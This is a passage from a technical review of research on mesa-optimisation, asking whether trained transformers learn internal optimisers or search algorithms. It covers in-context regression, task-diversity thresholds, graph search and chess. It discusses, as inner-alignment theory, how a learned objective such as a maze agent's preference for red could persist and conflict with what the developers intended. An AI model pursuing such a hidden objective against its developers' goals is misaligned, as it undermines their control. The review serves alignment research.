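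The first layer learned to copy each item next to its successor, which produced the pairs of inputs and targets that a learning algorithm needs. Later layers fitted a rule to these pairs. As sequences got longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as the errors of a hand-designed algorithm did after three and seven steps. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned this algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks.

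When every sequence used the same matrix, the researchers found no evidence of these algorithms. Even a one-layer network did far better than a step of gradient descent, apparently because it had stored the matrix in its parameters. This fits the 2019 claim that training favours learned optimisers when situations vary, although the experiment compares only the two extremes of variation.

The learned algorithm also makes a characteristic mistake. When the researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression examples, the copying layer paired each input with its label but also paired each label with the next, unrelated input. As a result, performance briefly got worse before it improved, as sometimes happens in large language models. A least-squares program given the same faulty pairs showed the same temporary decline.

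If ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem outright should do better. von Oswald and colleagues built one and called it the mesa-layer. Given keys k<sub>i</sub> and values v<sub>i</sub>, it finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σ ‖v<sub>i</sub> − Φk<sub>i</sub>‖² + ‖Φ‖²/2λ

and applies it to the current query. The second term discourages large entries, more strongly when λ is small. In the two-point example, a mesa-layer with a large λ would go almost straight to the answer of 6. It updates its solution as each token arrives, but it cannot process all tokens in parallel, which is a disadvantage in training. The name is slightly confusing, because engineers build this optimiser into the network and training only chooses what it works on.

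On the artificial sequences, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven layers. The researchers then trained small models on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Replacing linear attention with mesa-layers consistently improved predictions, and two-layer models with a mesa-layer essentially matched standard ones. The researchers thought this suggested that mesa-optimisation might be happening in conventional transformers, but wrote that the results were "not sufficient to make claims" about it. Their caution seems right, because a built-in least-squares solver can be useful for language even if ordinary models never learn one.

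### When training provably gets there

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* that training can reach the one-step algorithm in a simplified setting. A single linear attention layer learns to predict sequences in which every coordinate of an item is multiplied by a fixed number of absolute value 1 to give the next item. Training converges to one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with that step starting from a matrix of zeros, if the layer's parameters start in a particular diagonal pattern and the first item comes from a suitably symmetric distribution. For the distribution, independent coordinates with the same distribution, an average of zero and finite moments are enough.

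Gradient descent provably reaches a learned optimiser in this case, but the proof requires training to start close to one. The starting pattern already computes a step of gradient descent, with the wrong learning rate. Training changes only two numbers, whose product sets that rate, and leaves everything else at zero. In simulations, models that started with random parameters ended in a similar diagonal pattern and predicted equally well, which is some evidence that the result extends beyond the proof.

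The learned algorithm can still predict badly. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, predictions average one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequences are. This happens because the layer uses one learning rate for sequences that need different ones. If the starting values have a variance of 1, the prediction for each coordinate in a long sequence is the correct value multiplied by x²/5, where x is that coordinate's starting value. The prediction is therefore 20% of the correct value when x is 1, 80% when x is 2, and 180% when x is 3. The algorithm works if the first item has only one non-zero coordinate, always of the same size, because one learning rate then suits every sequence.

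Zheng and colleagues also proved that training does not converge to plain gradient descent when every sequence starts with the same item, a list of ones. Their simulations suggest that it instead converges to a version of gradient descent that adjusts its steps differently in different directions.

In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) compared shallow and deep networks that pass the same total amount of information between tokens. They found that depth helps only if what one layer learns about the hidden rule changes what the next layer should look for. This does not happen when the rule's weights come from a normal distribution, and in that case a single layer does as well as a deep network when there are many examples.

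The result is different if the possible rules form a tree. For example, a tree with ten levels of branching has 1,023 branching points. Each corresponds to one coordinate, and the rule depends only on the ten coordinates along one path. A ten-layer network can check one branching point per layer and use each result to determine which to check next, whereas a one-layer network's measurements must all be fixed in advance. Trained networks behaved as this theory predicts, and the researchers confirmed, by altering intermediate representations, that these representations controlled what later layers checked.

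Raj and Reddy describe this as an adaptive search over hypotheses. It is closer to ordinary search than a fixed series of gradient steps is, because each layer concentrates on the possibilities that remain. It also gives a more specific reason than the 2019 paper did to expect depth to matter. How much depth helps depends on the structure of the task, and on some tasks it doesn't help.

### Do language models do this with their prompts?

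Apart from the small models trained on the Pile, these networks learned from artificial data rather than ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the literature conflates the claim that some setting of a transformer's parameters implements gradient descent on its input with the claim that training on text produces such a setting. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

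Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the second claim. The 2022 experiments trained and tested networks on the same type of task, whereas language models pick up in-context learning from text not arranged into tasks. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMa-7B, the hand-built construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order, as Shen and colleagues showed by giving LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning the model on the examples, and found that the two changed its outputs in different ways. Fu and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues had concluded from their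 own language experiments that the two behave similarly.

Parts of this objection have answers. The 2023 experiments of von Oswald and colleagues used next-item prediction, so a network doesn't need explicit regression training to learn a regression algorithm. However, each of their artificial sequences followed one simple rule throughout. The argument from zeros is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues pointed out in 2022, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Many matrices without zeros have the same products.

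Sensitivity to order rules out exact gradient descent on the whole batch, but not every related algorithm. In a language model, each token can use only earlier ones, so the first example gets less correction than the last. If the first label in the two-point example were 3 instead of 2, two such layers would predict 5.19 with the examples in their original order and 5.31 in reverse order. Without the restriction, they would predict 4.95 in either order.

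The fine-tuning comparisons are harder to answer. A defender can say the language model trains a small model hidden in its activations, so fine-tuning the whole network is the wrong comparison. Shen and colleagues anticipated this objection and also fine-tuned parts of the network, but they could test only the parts that seemed plausible. If the hidden model could be anywhere and use any variant of gradient descent, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute.

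Function vectors, which are internal summaries of the task that the examples demonstrate, offer a rival explanation of in-context learning. According to Raj and Reddy, researchers consistently find them in the middle layers of language models with billions of parameters. If a researcher copies a function vector into a different prompt, the model performs the original task there. A model could form such a summary by recognising a task it already knows, without step-by-step fitting, or by inference like that in the tree example. The evidence from language models therefore counts against the claim that in-context learning simply is gradient descent, but it leaves open whether some of their layers do something similar.

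### An objective that lasts for one prompt

Even a language model that ran gradient descent on its prompt would lack a target that persists when the prompt changes, which is what the 2019 argument was concerned with. The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) define a loss that is lowest at w = 2. If they are replaced with (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same layer moves just as readily towards w = −1. The parameters retain the form of the loss, the learning rate and perhaps a slight preference for small weights, but the examples determine which answer counts as good.

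Unlike the regression networks, the maze agent that learned to reach red objects would keep that target in every new maze and use it to choose between routes, whether or not anything in the maze indicated that red was desirable. This persistence would allow a mesa-objective to conflict with the objective the developers intended.

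## Experiments that vary model size and task diversity together

In most of the regression experiments, every input followed a new rule. If training repeats the same rules instead, a network can do well either by storing the rules and working out which one applies, or by learning a general method that fits whatever rule the examples follow. The stored rules work like a large set of heuristics, while the general method may be a learned optimiser in the loose sense. Researchers can therefore test the capacity claim by varying the network's size and the number of distinct tasks in its training data, and seeing which solution the network learns.

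In most of these experiments, the only evidence that a network has learned the general method is its performance, usually on tasks that weren't in its training data. In some, the general method only has to copy a label or count symbols from earlier in the input, which isn't optimisation in either sense.

### Learning to learn from scrambled images

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues created thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random matrix and multiplied the pixels of every image by it, which scrambled the images. They also shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received up to 100 images from one task and predicted each image's label before receiving the correct one.

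For comparison, the researchers trained simpler networks that saw only one image at a time. The number of tasks these networks could fit grew in proportion to their size, as expected if each task takes up a fixed amount of storage. But a large enough transformer trained on at least 8,192 tasks could handle a seemingly unlimited number, including new ones.

Kirsch and colleagues measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the first and last predictions in a sequence. With few training tasks, accuracy didn't improve over the sequence, because the transformer had memorised the tasks and could label each image straight away. With more tasks, accuracy improved only on the training tasks, which suggests that the transformer was using the examples to identify the task. With many tasks, accuracy also improved on new ones, even when the images showed clothing instead of digits. After 99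 examples, a transformer trained only on digits classified 62% of the clothing images correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same number of examples.

Near the boundary between memorising and learning in general, the outcome depended partly on chance. With about 6,000 tasks, small transformers that differed only in their random seed ended up doing one or the other, with almost none in between. The ones that learned the general method had a lower training loss. The others had the capacity to learn it too, and it would have lowered their loss, but training didn't reach it.

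Training could also stall. In one case the loss hardly fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, and with too many tasks some networks had not left it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same order of labels in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Memorising a little apparently helped the network reach the general method, even though the two compete later. The researchers conjecture that language also contains easy parts of this kind.

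They then compared transformers with several kinds of recurrent network. Networks with the same amount of state learned new tasks about equally well, although their parameter counts differed greatly. The transformer's state, which is its keys and values, comes to roughly 200,000 numbers for 100 examples, whereas a standard recurrent network of the same width carries about 500 from one step to the next. After training on digit tasks, the recurrent network reached 25% accuracy on new ones and the transformer reached 74%.

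This supports Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 claim that state matters, but not their reason, which was that state gives a model extra time to compute. The recurrent network takes more sequential steps than the transformer but still learned much less, so in these tasks state seems to help by giving the model room to store information from the examples. The comparison is imperfect because larger versions of the recurrent network were hard to train.

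### Larger networks that need more tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that size had the opposite effect. They used linear regression with eight weights per rule and up to 16 noisy examples per input. Each network trained on a fixed set of rules, but with new examples every time. In the standard run, the network trained on 128 million inputs.

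The researchers compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages all the training rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better, and achieves the lowest possible training loss. The general predictor is ridge regression, which is optimal when any rule could come up.

The memorising predictor and ridge regression give very different answers on new rules. Suppose the training rules were y = x and y = −x, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow y = 2x. With a noise variance of 0.25, the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on y = x, the closer of the two training rules, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7, which is much closer to the correct answer of 6.

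With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. As the number of rules grew, they became more like ridge regression. To find where the change happened, the researchers gave the transformers more training data without adding rules. The extra data made them less like ridge regression below a certain number of rules and more like it above that number, even though the memorising predictor would still have had a lower training loss there.

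This threshold depended on the size of the network:

| Network | Layers | Width | Threshold (number of rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 64 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Base | 8 | 128 | 16,384 to 32,768 |

With 8,192 rules, further training moved the small network towards the general method and the larger one away from it, the reverse of what the capacity claim would suggest. But the small network was less accurate overall. For rules with 32 weights, Raventós and colleagues used a 12-layer network of width 256 so that it could match ridge regression at all. A network needs a certain size to run the general method well, even if a smaller one starts using it sooner.

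The simplest explanation for the higher threshold is that a larger network can store more rules. The small network has about 0.2 million parameters and the larger one 1.6 million, by the usual formula for a transformer's layers (12 × layers × width²). The parameter counts and the thresholds both differ by a factor of about eight. Making the small network either wider or deeper also raised its threshold.

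However, widening the larger network further did not raise its threshold. It is also unclear whether either network had run out of storage. At the threshold, each had nearly 70 parameters per rule. If each parameter stores 2 to 3.6 bits, that is enough for about 17 to 30 bits for each of a rule's eight weights. But besides storing the rules, the memorising predictor has to compare the examples with thousands of them within one forward pass.

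Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the general behaviour was only imprecise memory of the training rules. They built a predictor that replaced each stored rule with a range of similar rules, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new rules. The transformer still outperformed this predictor. Penalising large parameters lowered the task diversity threshold but made the networks less accurate.

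The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a rule, reaching about 65,000 rules for 32 weights. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of possible rules, which is exponential. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar relationship for a simplified attention layer in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. As the number of weights grows without limit, the number of tasks must grow in proportion to it, and the number of training inputs in proportion to its square. The layer then changes from memorising to general learning at a definite level of diversity.

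We can learn little about capacity from the theory, because when each rule has *d* weights, the layer always has *d*(*d* + 1) adjustable parameters, so making it larger also makes the problem harder. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows a model through training instead. The loss on new tasks rises as training continues with few tasks, but falls steadily with many.

### A race between copying and memorising

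A network could stop memorising for reasons other than a shortage of storage. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) showed that their network's switch from memorising to generalising depended on which solution training found first.

The researchers created a fixed set of random items, each with a random label of +1 or −1. The network received 100 labelled items followed by a repeat of one of them without its label. It could supply the missing label by remembering it from training or by copying it from the earlier item in the input. The researchers tested copying with new items, and tested memory with familiar items whose labelled copy they left out of the input.

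The network had one attention layer followed by an MLP block. It memorised the labels and never learned to copy when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, but learned to copy without memorising when there were far more. If limited storage caused this switch, the MLP block should have been unable to memorise much more than 10,000 labels. Nguyen and Reddy measured how quickly MLPs of the same type memorised between 500 and 50,000 items, and found no sign that they were running out of capacity.

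Their explanation treats attention and the MLP block as nearly independent circuits. Attention copies, the MLP block memorises, and the network adds their outputs. Both circuits learn from whatever error remains. The copying circuit learns slowly at first because attention is spread over all 100 items, so the matching item has little influence. If the MLP block removes nearly all the error in the meantime, the copying circuit has little left to learn from.

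In their simplified model, the network learns to copy if

N√(2π) · e<sup>−β₀</sup> < T(K)

The left side is the time needed to learn copying without competition. N is the number of labelled items in each input, and β₀ is how strongly attention favours matching items at the start of training. T(K) is the time the MLP block needs to memorise K items, and in the experiments it grew roughly as K<sup>0.7</sup>. Ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise, while the time needed to learn copying stays the same. Above some number of items, the model learns copying before it can memorise them.

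The formula also predicts an effect unrelated to storage. If inputs contain twice as many items, copying takes twice as long to learn, so the threshold should rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or about 2.7. In general, the threshold should grow with the number of items, N, as N<sup>1.43</sup>, and Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41. The formula also explains why networks near the threshold can end up with either solution, as the image networks did. Raising β₀ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the threshold by about 13%, so the random starting values can determine which solution a network learns.

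The ability to copy can later disappear. Once copying works, so little error remains that memorising continues much more slowly. If training also penalises large parameters in the attention layer, the copying circuit lasts only while it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty. As the MLP block memorises more labels, copying contributes less, and the penalty gradually shrinks the circuit's parameters. Accuracy on new items eventually falls back to chance. In these experiments, this happened when the penalty on the attention layer was much heavier than that on the MLP block. The simplified model predicts that copying remains if the copying circuit isn't penalised.

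A test at a single point in training can be misleading, because a network that fails on new items may never have learned the general method, or may have learned it and then lost it.

Nguyen and Reddy did not vary the size of the network, and they allow that capacity could matter elsewhere. Size might also affect whether memorisation or copying develops first, even when the network can store every item. If a larger MLP block memorises faster, copying has less time to develop, so the network needs more items for copying to come first. That would match the regression experiments, in which the larger network had a higher threshold.

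### What wider networks pay for complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between memorising and general learning as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising strategy usually has a lower loss on the training tasks than the general one, but it is more complex because it includes a description of every task.

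One setting uses urns that contain balls of eight types in different proportions. The network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorising strategy works out which of the training urns the balls came from. The general strategy counts the balls of each type and gives each type a probability proportional to its count plus one. The other settings are linear regression and a noisy version of the item-and-label task.

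Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it gradually weighed the evidence for the two strategies. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γN<sup>1−α</sup> · ΔL − ln 2 · (K<sub>M</sub><sup>β</sup> − K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup>)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is than the general strategy's. K<sub>M</sub> and K<sub>G</sub> are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies, which the researchers estimated by writing each strategy as a program and compressing it. The loss term grows with training, while the complexity term stays the same. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence builds up, and β determines how heavily complexity counts. The network behaves mostly like the general strategy when η is negative and mostly like the memorising strategy when η is positive.

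In an invented example, the general program takes 10,000 bits and the memorising one takes a million. With α = 0.5, γ = 50 and ΔL = 0.1, the loss term is 5√N. With β = 0.5, the complexity term is 0.693 × (1,000 − 100), or about 624. After 10,000 steps the loss term is 500, which is less than 624, so the general strategy is ahead. The memorising strategy overtakes it after about 15,600 steps, when 5√N reaches 624.

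Lowering β to 0.4 reduces the complexity term to about 147. The memorising strategy then takes over after only 860 steps. The table also shows the case where there are more tasks and the memorising program grows to four million bits.

| Length of memorising program | Steps until memorising wins, β = 0.5 | Steps until memorising wins, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 15,600 | 860 |
| 4 million bits | 69,400 | 3,000 |

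Adding tasks delays memorising, and lowering β makes it happen sooner. The delay would be even longer if the added tasks also reduced the loss advantage of memorising (ΔL), as they often do. In this example, halving ΔL quadruples the number of steps.

In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used MLP blocks of width 32, 256 and 512 and kept the rest of the transformer the same. Wider networks continued to memorise at higher task diversity, and the best-fitting β fell as width increased. They suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less and so memorise more.

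This counts against Hubinger's reply that larger models keep, or even strengthen, their preference for simple solutions. It could still be consistent with the stronger simplicity bias that Wilson reported in larger language models. Wilson's evidence concerned the sequences a model generates, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues measured how readily a network stores its training tasks, and a larger model could both generate simpler sequences and store its training tasks more readily.

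The formula predicts behaviour well. With only three adjustable constants for each setting and network configuration, it had an average correlation of 0.97 with the networks' behaviour on the urn task. The researchers tested it on combinations of diversity and training time that they had not used to fit it. The complexity explanation is less secure. The researchers chose β to match each network's behaviour, so a lower β in wider networks is partly another way of describing their greater memorisation. Wider networks might simply memorise faster, as in the race between circuits.

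Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the finding that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 rules, networks moved closer to both ideal predictors during training, but faster towards the memorising one. Both observations can be true because the two predictors' outputs become more alike as the number of rules grows. The disagreement is about what would happen with much more training.

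The change back to memorising could take a very long time. To observe it in the urn task, the researchers trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million with 256 and 10 million with 512. If the memorising and general strategies make almost the same predictions, ΔL is close to zero and the general strategy could last indefinitely.

### Two thresholds

A later experiment combines the explanations based on speed and capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated using one of a fixed set of tables, which gave the probabilities for the next symbol based only on the current one. The network could predict the next symbol by memorising the tables and identifying the right one, or by looking back at what had followed the current symbol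 earlier in the sequence.

They found two thresholds in the number of tables:

| Number of tables | First main strategy | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Memorising | Memorising |
| Between the thresholds | General | Memorising |
| Above the upper threshold | General | General |

Every network first went through a short phase in which it used only the overall frequency of each symbol. The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first, as in Nguyen and Reddy's network. With enough tables, the general circuit forms before the memorising one. The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity, because beyond it the network could no longer reliably store and retrieve any of the tables.

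Between the thresholds, the general strategy lasts longer as the number of tables approaches the upper threshold. Its duration was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap made it last about four times as long. Near the upper threshold, a researcher who stopped training at an ordinary point would probably never see the strategy fade.

The earlier studies may therefore have measured different boundaries. Nguyen and Reddy looked at whether the general method appeared at all, which corresponds to the lower threshold. Raventós and colleagues looked at whether more training moved a network towards the general method or away from it. In their small networks below the threshold, predictions on new rules first moved closer to ridge regression and then away from it, the same pattern Gibson and colleagues found between their two thresholds. This kind of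 boundary should rise with capacity, as it did in the small network. In the larger network, the length of training or some other limit may have mattered more than width.

Model size has at least two effects. A network must be large enough to represent the general method, and the capacity claim holds up to that point. Beyond it, extra size also makes memorising easier, so whether the network learns the general method or memorises depends on task diversity and training time.

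Suppose three networks of different sizes train on 10,000 tasks. The smallest can neither store the tasks nor run the general method, so it learns rough heuristics. The middle one can run the general method but can't store all the tasks, so it keeps the general method however long it trains. The largest has room for both. It may learn the general method first and later replace it with stored tasks, or it may memorise the tasks so quickly that the general method never forms. With a million tasks, the largest network might behave as the middle one did with 10,000. No single experiment has shown this whole sequence, but it fits the results of all these studies.

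It also resembles the toy model of diversity with a storage limit added, in which more room for heuristics could reduce the use of search. The experiments also show that training may pass through the general solution before reaching the memorised one. A larger model could therefore be more likely to contain a learned algorithm halfway through training and less likely at the end.

### Broad text

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, offer a way to think about how the balance between memorising and general learning shifts when developers add text as well as parameters, as they usually do. In their artificial corpus, each document has one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for K different words. A model can learn all the topics or estimate a document's word probabilities from its words so far.

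Describing the topics takes about D × K numbers, so a model can learn them well only when the corpus contains many more words than that. With N documents of T words each, the extra loss from not knowing the topics exactly is about

D(K − 1) / 2NT

With 512 topics, 32 different words and documents of 128 words, the topics have about 16,000 adjustable probabilities. A corpus of 1,280 documents contains about ten words for each probability and leaves an extra loss of about 0.05. The amount of data needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics, so if there are enough topics, a model learns the general method first. Adding more topics lengthens the period before memorising takes over. Small transformers followed these predictions closely, without any fitted constants.

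In this theory, collecting more text on the same topics moves the model towards memorising them. If the number of documents and the number of topics both double, the number of words per topic stays the same, so the longer corpus doesn't encourage memorising. Whether larger training sets favour the general method therefore depends on how much of the additional text covers new topics. Cagnetta and Christensen assume a model large enough to learn every topic.

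Real text should preserve the general method because a few words and subjects are very common, while a great many are rare. Nguyen and Reddy point out that when the distribution is uneven enough, rare items account for most of the remaining error and the network never fully memorises them, so the copying circuit always has something to learn from. Language models are also far too small to store their whole training text, so they probably have to rely on the prompt for rare or new material.

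For common tasks, memorising may be the better solution even when the training corpus is very large and varied. A model that has seen millions of translations from French only needs to recognise the task from the three examples in a prompt, not learn it from them. This corresponds to the middle phase of the image experiments. Larger models can memorise more tasks, so they may need the general method only for unusual ones. Lu and colleagues note that in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved dramatically with the number of parameters. This would be expected if general learning requires a minimum model size, but the larger models could also have improved because they recognised more of the tasks.

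It is hard to tell which, partly because nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues raise this problem. A million nearly identical product pages might count as a million tasks or as one. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) defines diversity by how many different directions the tasks cover instead of how many tasks there are. More diversity by this measure shortens the training plateau in both a simplified attention layer and a GPT-2 transformer, whereas more tasks lengthened the plateau in the image experiments. The two measures can have different effects, so the thresholds of 8,192 image tasks or 16,384 regression rules cannot be converted into an amount of text.

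How much task diversity reduces accuracy on the training tasks also depends on the type of model. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares models that can learn new internal features with kernel learners, whose features stay fixed. More diversity improved performance on new tasks in both. That was the main effect on the feature learner, but the kernel learner also became less accurate on its training tasks. Transformers learn features, so they may lose little of what they have stored when trained on a varied corpus.

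The results apply more directly to fine-tuning, where the number of tasks usually stays small even when the model is large. Extra capacity is then more likely to lead the model to memorise answers than to learn a new general algorithm, although it may keep the general methods it learned in pretraining. During pretraining, a larger model is more likely to learn and keep general methods if the variety of the text grows faster than the model's capacity to memorise it.

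## Experiments on search in games, mazes and graphs

The general methods in those experiments did not have to predict where a course of action would lead, so evidence about the strict sense of "optimiser" comes from networks trained on tasks where comparing alternatives helps, such as finding routes, playing chess and pushing boxes around a warehouse. Researchers have examined the internals of several of these networks and changed their activations to test whether a suspected search controls the output. They have found better evidence of search than of a stored objective, and they have rarely repeated the analysis on networks of different sizes.

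### Reachable sets in graphs

Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find routes through graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links. In these graphs, the links run one way and never form a loop. The input lists the links in random order and names a start and a goal, and the network has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

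In graphs drawn at random, the goal is usually only a step or two from the start, and a network trained on them failed when the goal was further away. The researchers therefore designed graphs that required many different distances of lookahead. They also removed shortcuts, such as the start node always having no links leading into it. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples solved almost every test graph of up to 41 nodes.

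Inside the network, each node's position in the input holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. Attention enlarges this set by merging it with the set of a node at its outer boundary. If node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. This happens for all nodes at once, so the sets can double in size at every layer, much as route lengths doubled in the seven-round maze method.

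To test this account, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They altered the input to find which nodes each important weight depended on, then reconstructed the chain of merges that led to the output. Merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers, but not those of an untrained network. The learned algorithm often merged smaller sets than it could have. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more.

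This is a search, since the network explores every branch and picks one that leads to the goal. But the network barely has an internal objective. The goal comes from the prompt, as the target did in the regression experiments, and the network only checks whether a branch reaches it, without ranking those that do.

Larger networks were no more likely to learn the search. For networks with eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The researchers then fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and widened the network. Wider networks got stuck at a mediocre solution sooner, but width had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. The obstacle seems to be finding the algorithm through training, because even narrow networks can represent it and sometimes learn it. Extra width increased the range of algorithms the networks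 could represent without making training more likely to find this one.

That result counts against a simple version of the capacity claim, but results varied greatly between random seeds, and there were only four seeds for each size. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search, or that a curriculum of gradually harder problems might help. The type of graph also matters, as is clear from the title of a follow-up on connectivity and scale, *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025).

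Writing out the search helped only partly. Three layers were enough to learn each next step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall, because each example took more computation to process. More recently, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) combined the two approaches in theory, with a transformer that writes out a depth-first search while each layer looks twice as far ahead as the one before.

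### Working backwards through a tree

A smaller experiment gives a more complete picture of one network. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on tree-shaped graphs of 16 nodes. Given the links, the root and a goal at the end of a branch, the network had to output the whole path from root to goal. It succeeded on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

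The network traces the path backwards from the goal. Suppose the path runs from node 1 to 2, then 4, then the goal, 9. The first layer joins the two ends of each link into a single representation. The second finds the link that ends at 9 and copies its other end, 4. The third finds the link that ends at 4 and copies 2, and the fourth copies 1. The network now has the whole path and can output 2 as the first step. With six layers, it can trace back five links this way.

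If this account is right, the attention head in the third layer should write only the node two levels above the goal. Its output in one tree should therefore work just as well in any other tree with the same node in that position. The researchers swapped outputs between such trees, layer by layer, and the network kept almost all of its accuracy on paths of up to five steps.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions in the text that it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them to the main path where they overlap. Replacing what it had stored there had no effect on performance for paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but made performance considerably worse on longer ones. When even the joined paths are too short, the network falls back on a heuristic, favouring children of the current node that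 are not dead ends.

Climbing the tree from the goal does not involve choosing between alternatives, because each node has only one parent. Working backwards therefore turns the search problem into a series of lookups. The experiment shows multi-step reasoning towards a goal given in the prompt, but it does not show that the network compares candidates or has a lasting objective. It also tested only one size of network, with six layers, so it did not measure how adding layers would affect the limit of five levels.

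*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) returns to the same task with single-layer transformers. These write out the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, instead of computing it across several layers.

### Chess strength by model size

Chess is a harder test, because a network can't store or list all the positions. In the 2019 debate over AlphaZero, the commenter who doubted the capacity claim was willing to bet that a larger network would keep improving without a tree search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion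 estimates. During play, ordinary code runs the network once per legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

The table gives ratings from a tournament between the programs, on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 100-point lead scores about 64% against the weaker player. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The policy network in such a program proposes moves.

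| Player | Added search program | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
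| Stockfish 16 (50 milliseconds per legal move) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Larger networks did play better, so the commenter seems to have been right about performance, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, while roughly doubling the size after that added only 40. The largest network was still more than 400 points below the program that supplied its training data. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which isn't comparable with the ratings in the table.

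These ratings cannot show whether a network searches, because better heuristics and a search learned inside the network would both raise them. The largest transformer solved almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with its tree search, so it would be hard to tell from the answers alone which system had searched. Ruoss and colleagues rule out simple memorisation, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, but heuristics also work in new positions.

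The effect of depth is also ambiguous. The researchers compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. They suggest that a deeper network could run more steps of an iterative search. It could equally build more elaborate heuristics from simpler ones. Neither explanation accounts for the drop at four layers.

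The system as a whole compares candidate moves by an explicit score, the predicted chance of winning. But engineers wrote the code that makes the comparison, and Stockfish supplied the scores that the network learned to imitate. The experiment was not designed to find a learned search or a learned objective.

### Looking ahead in chess

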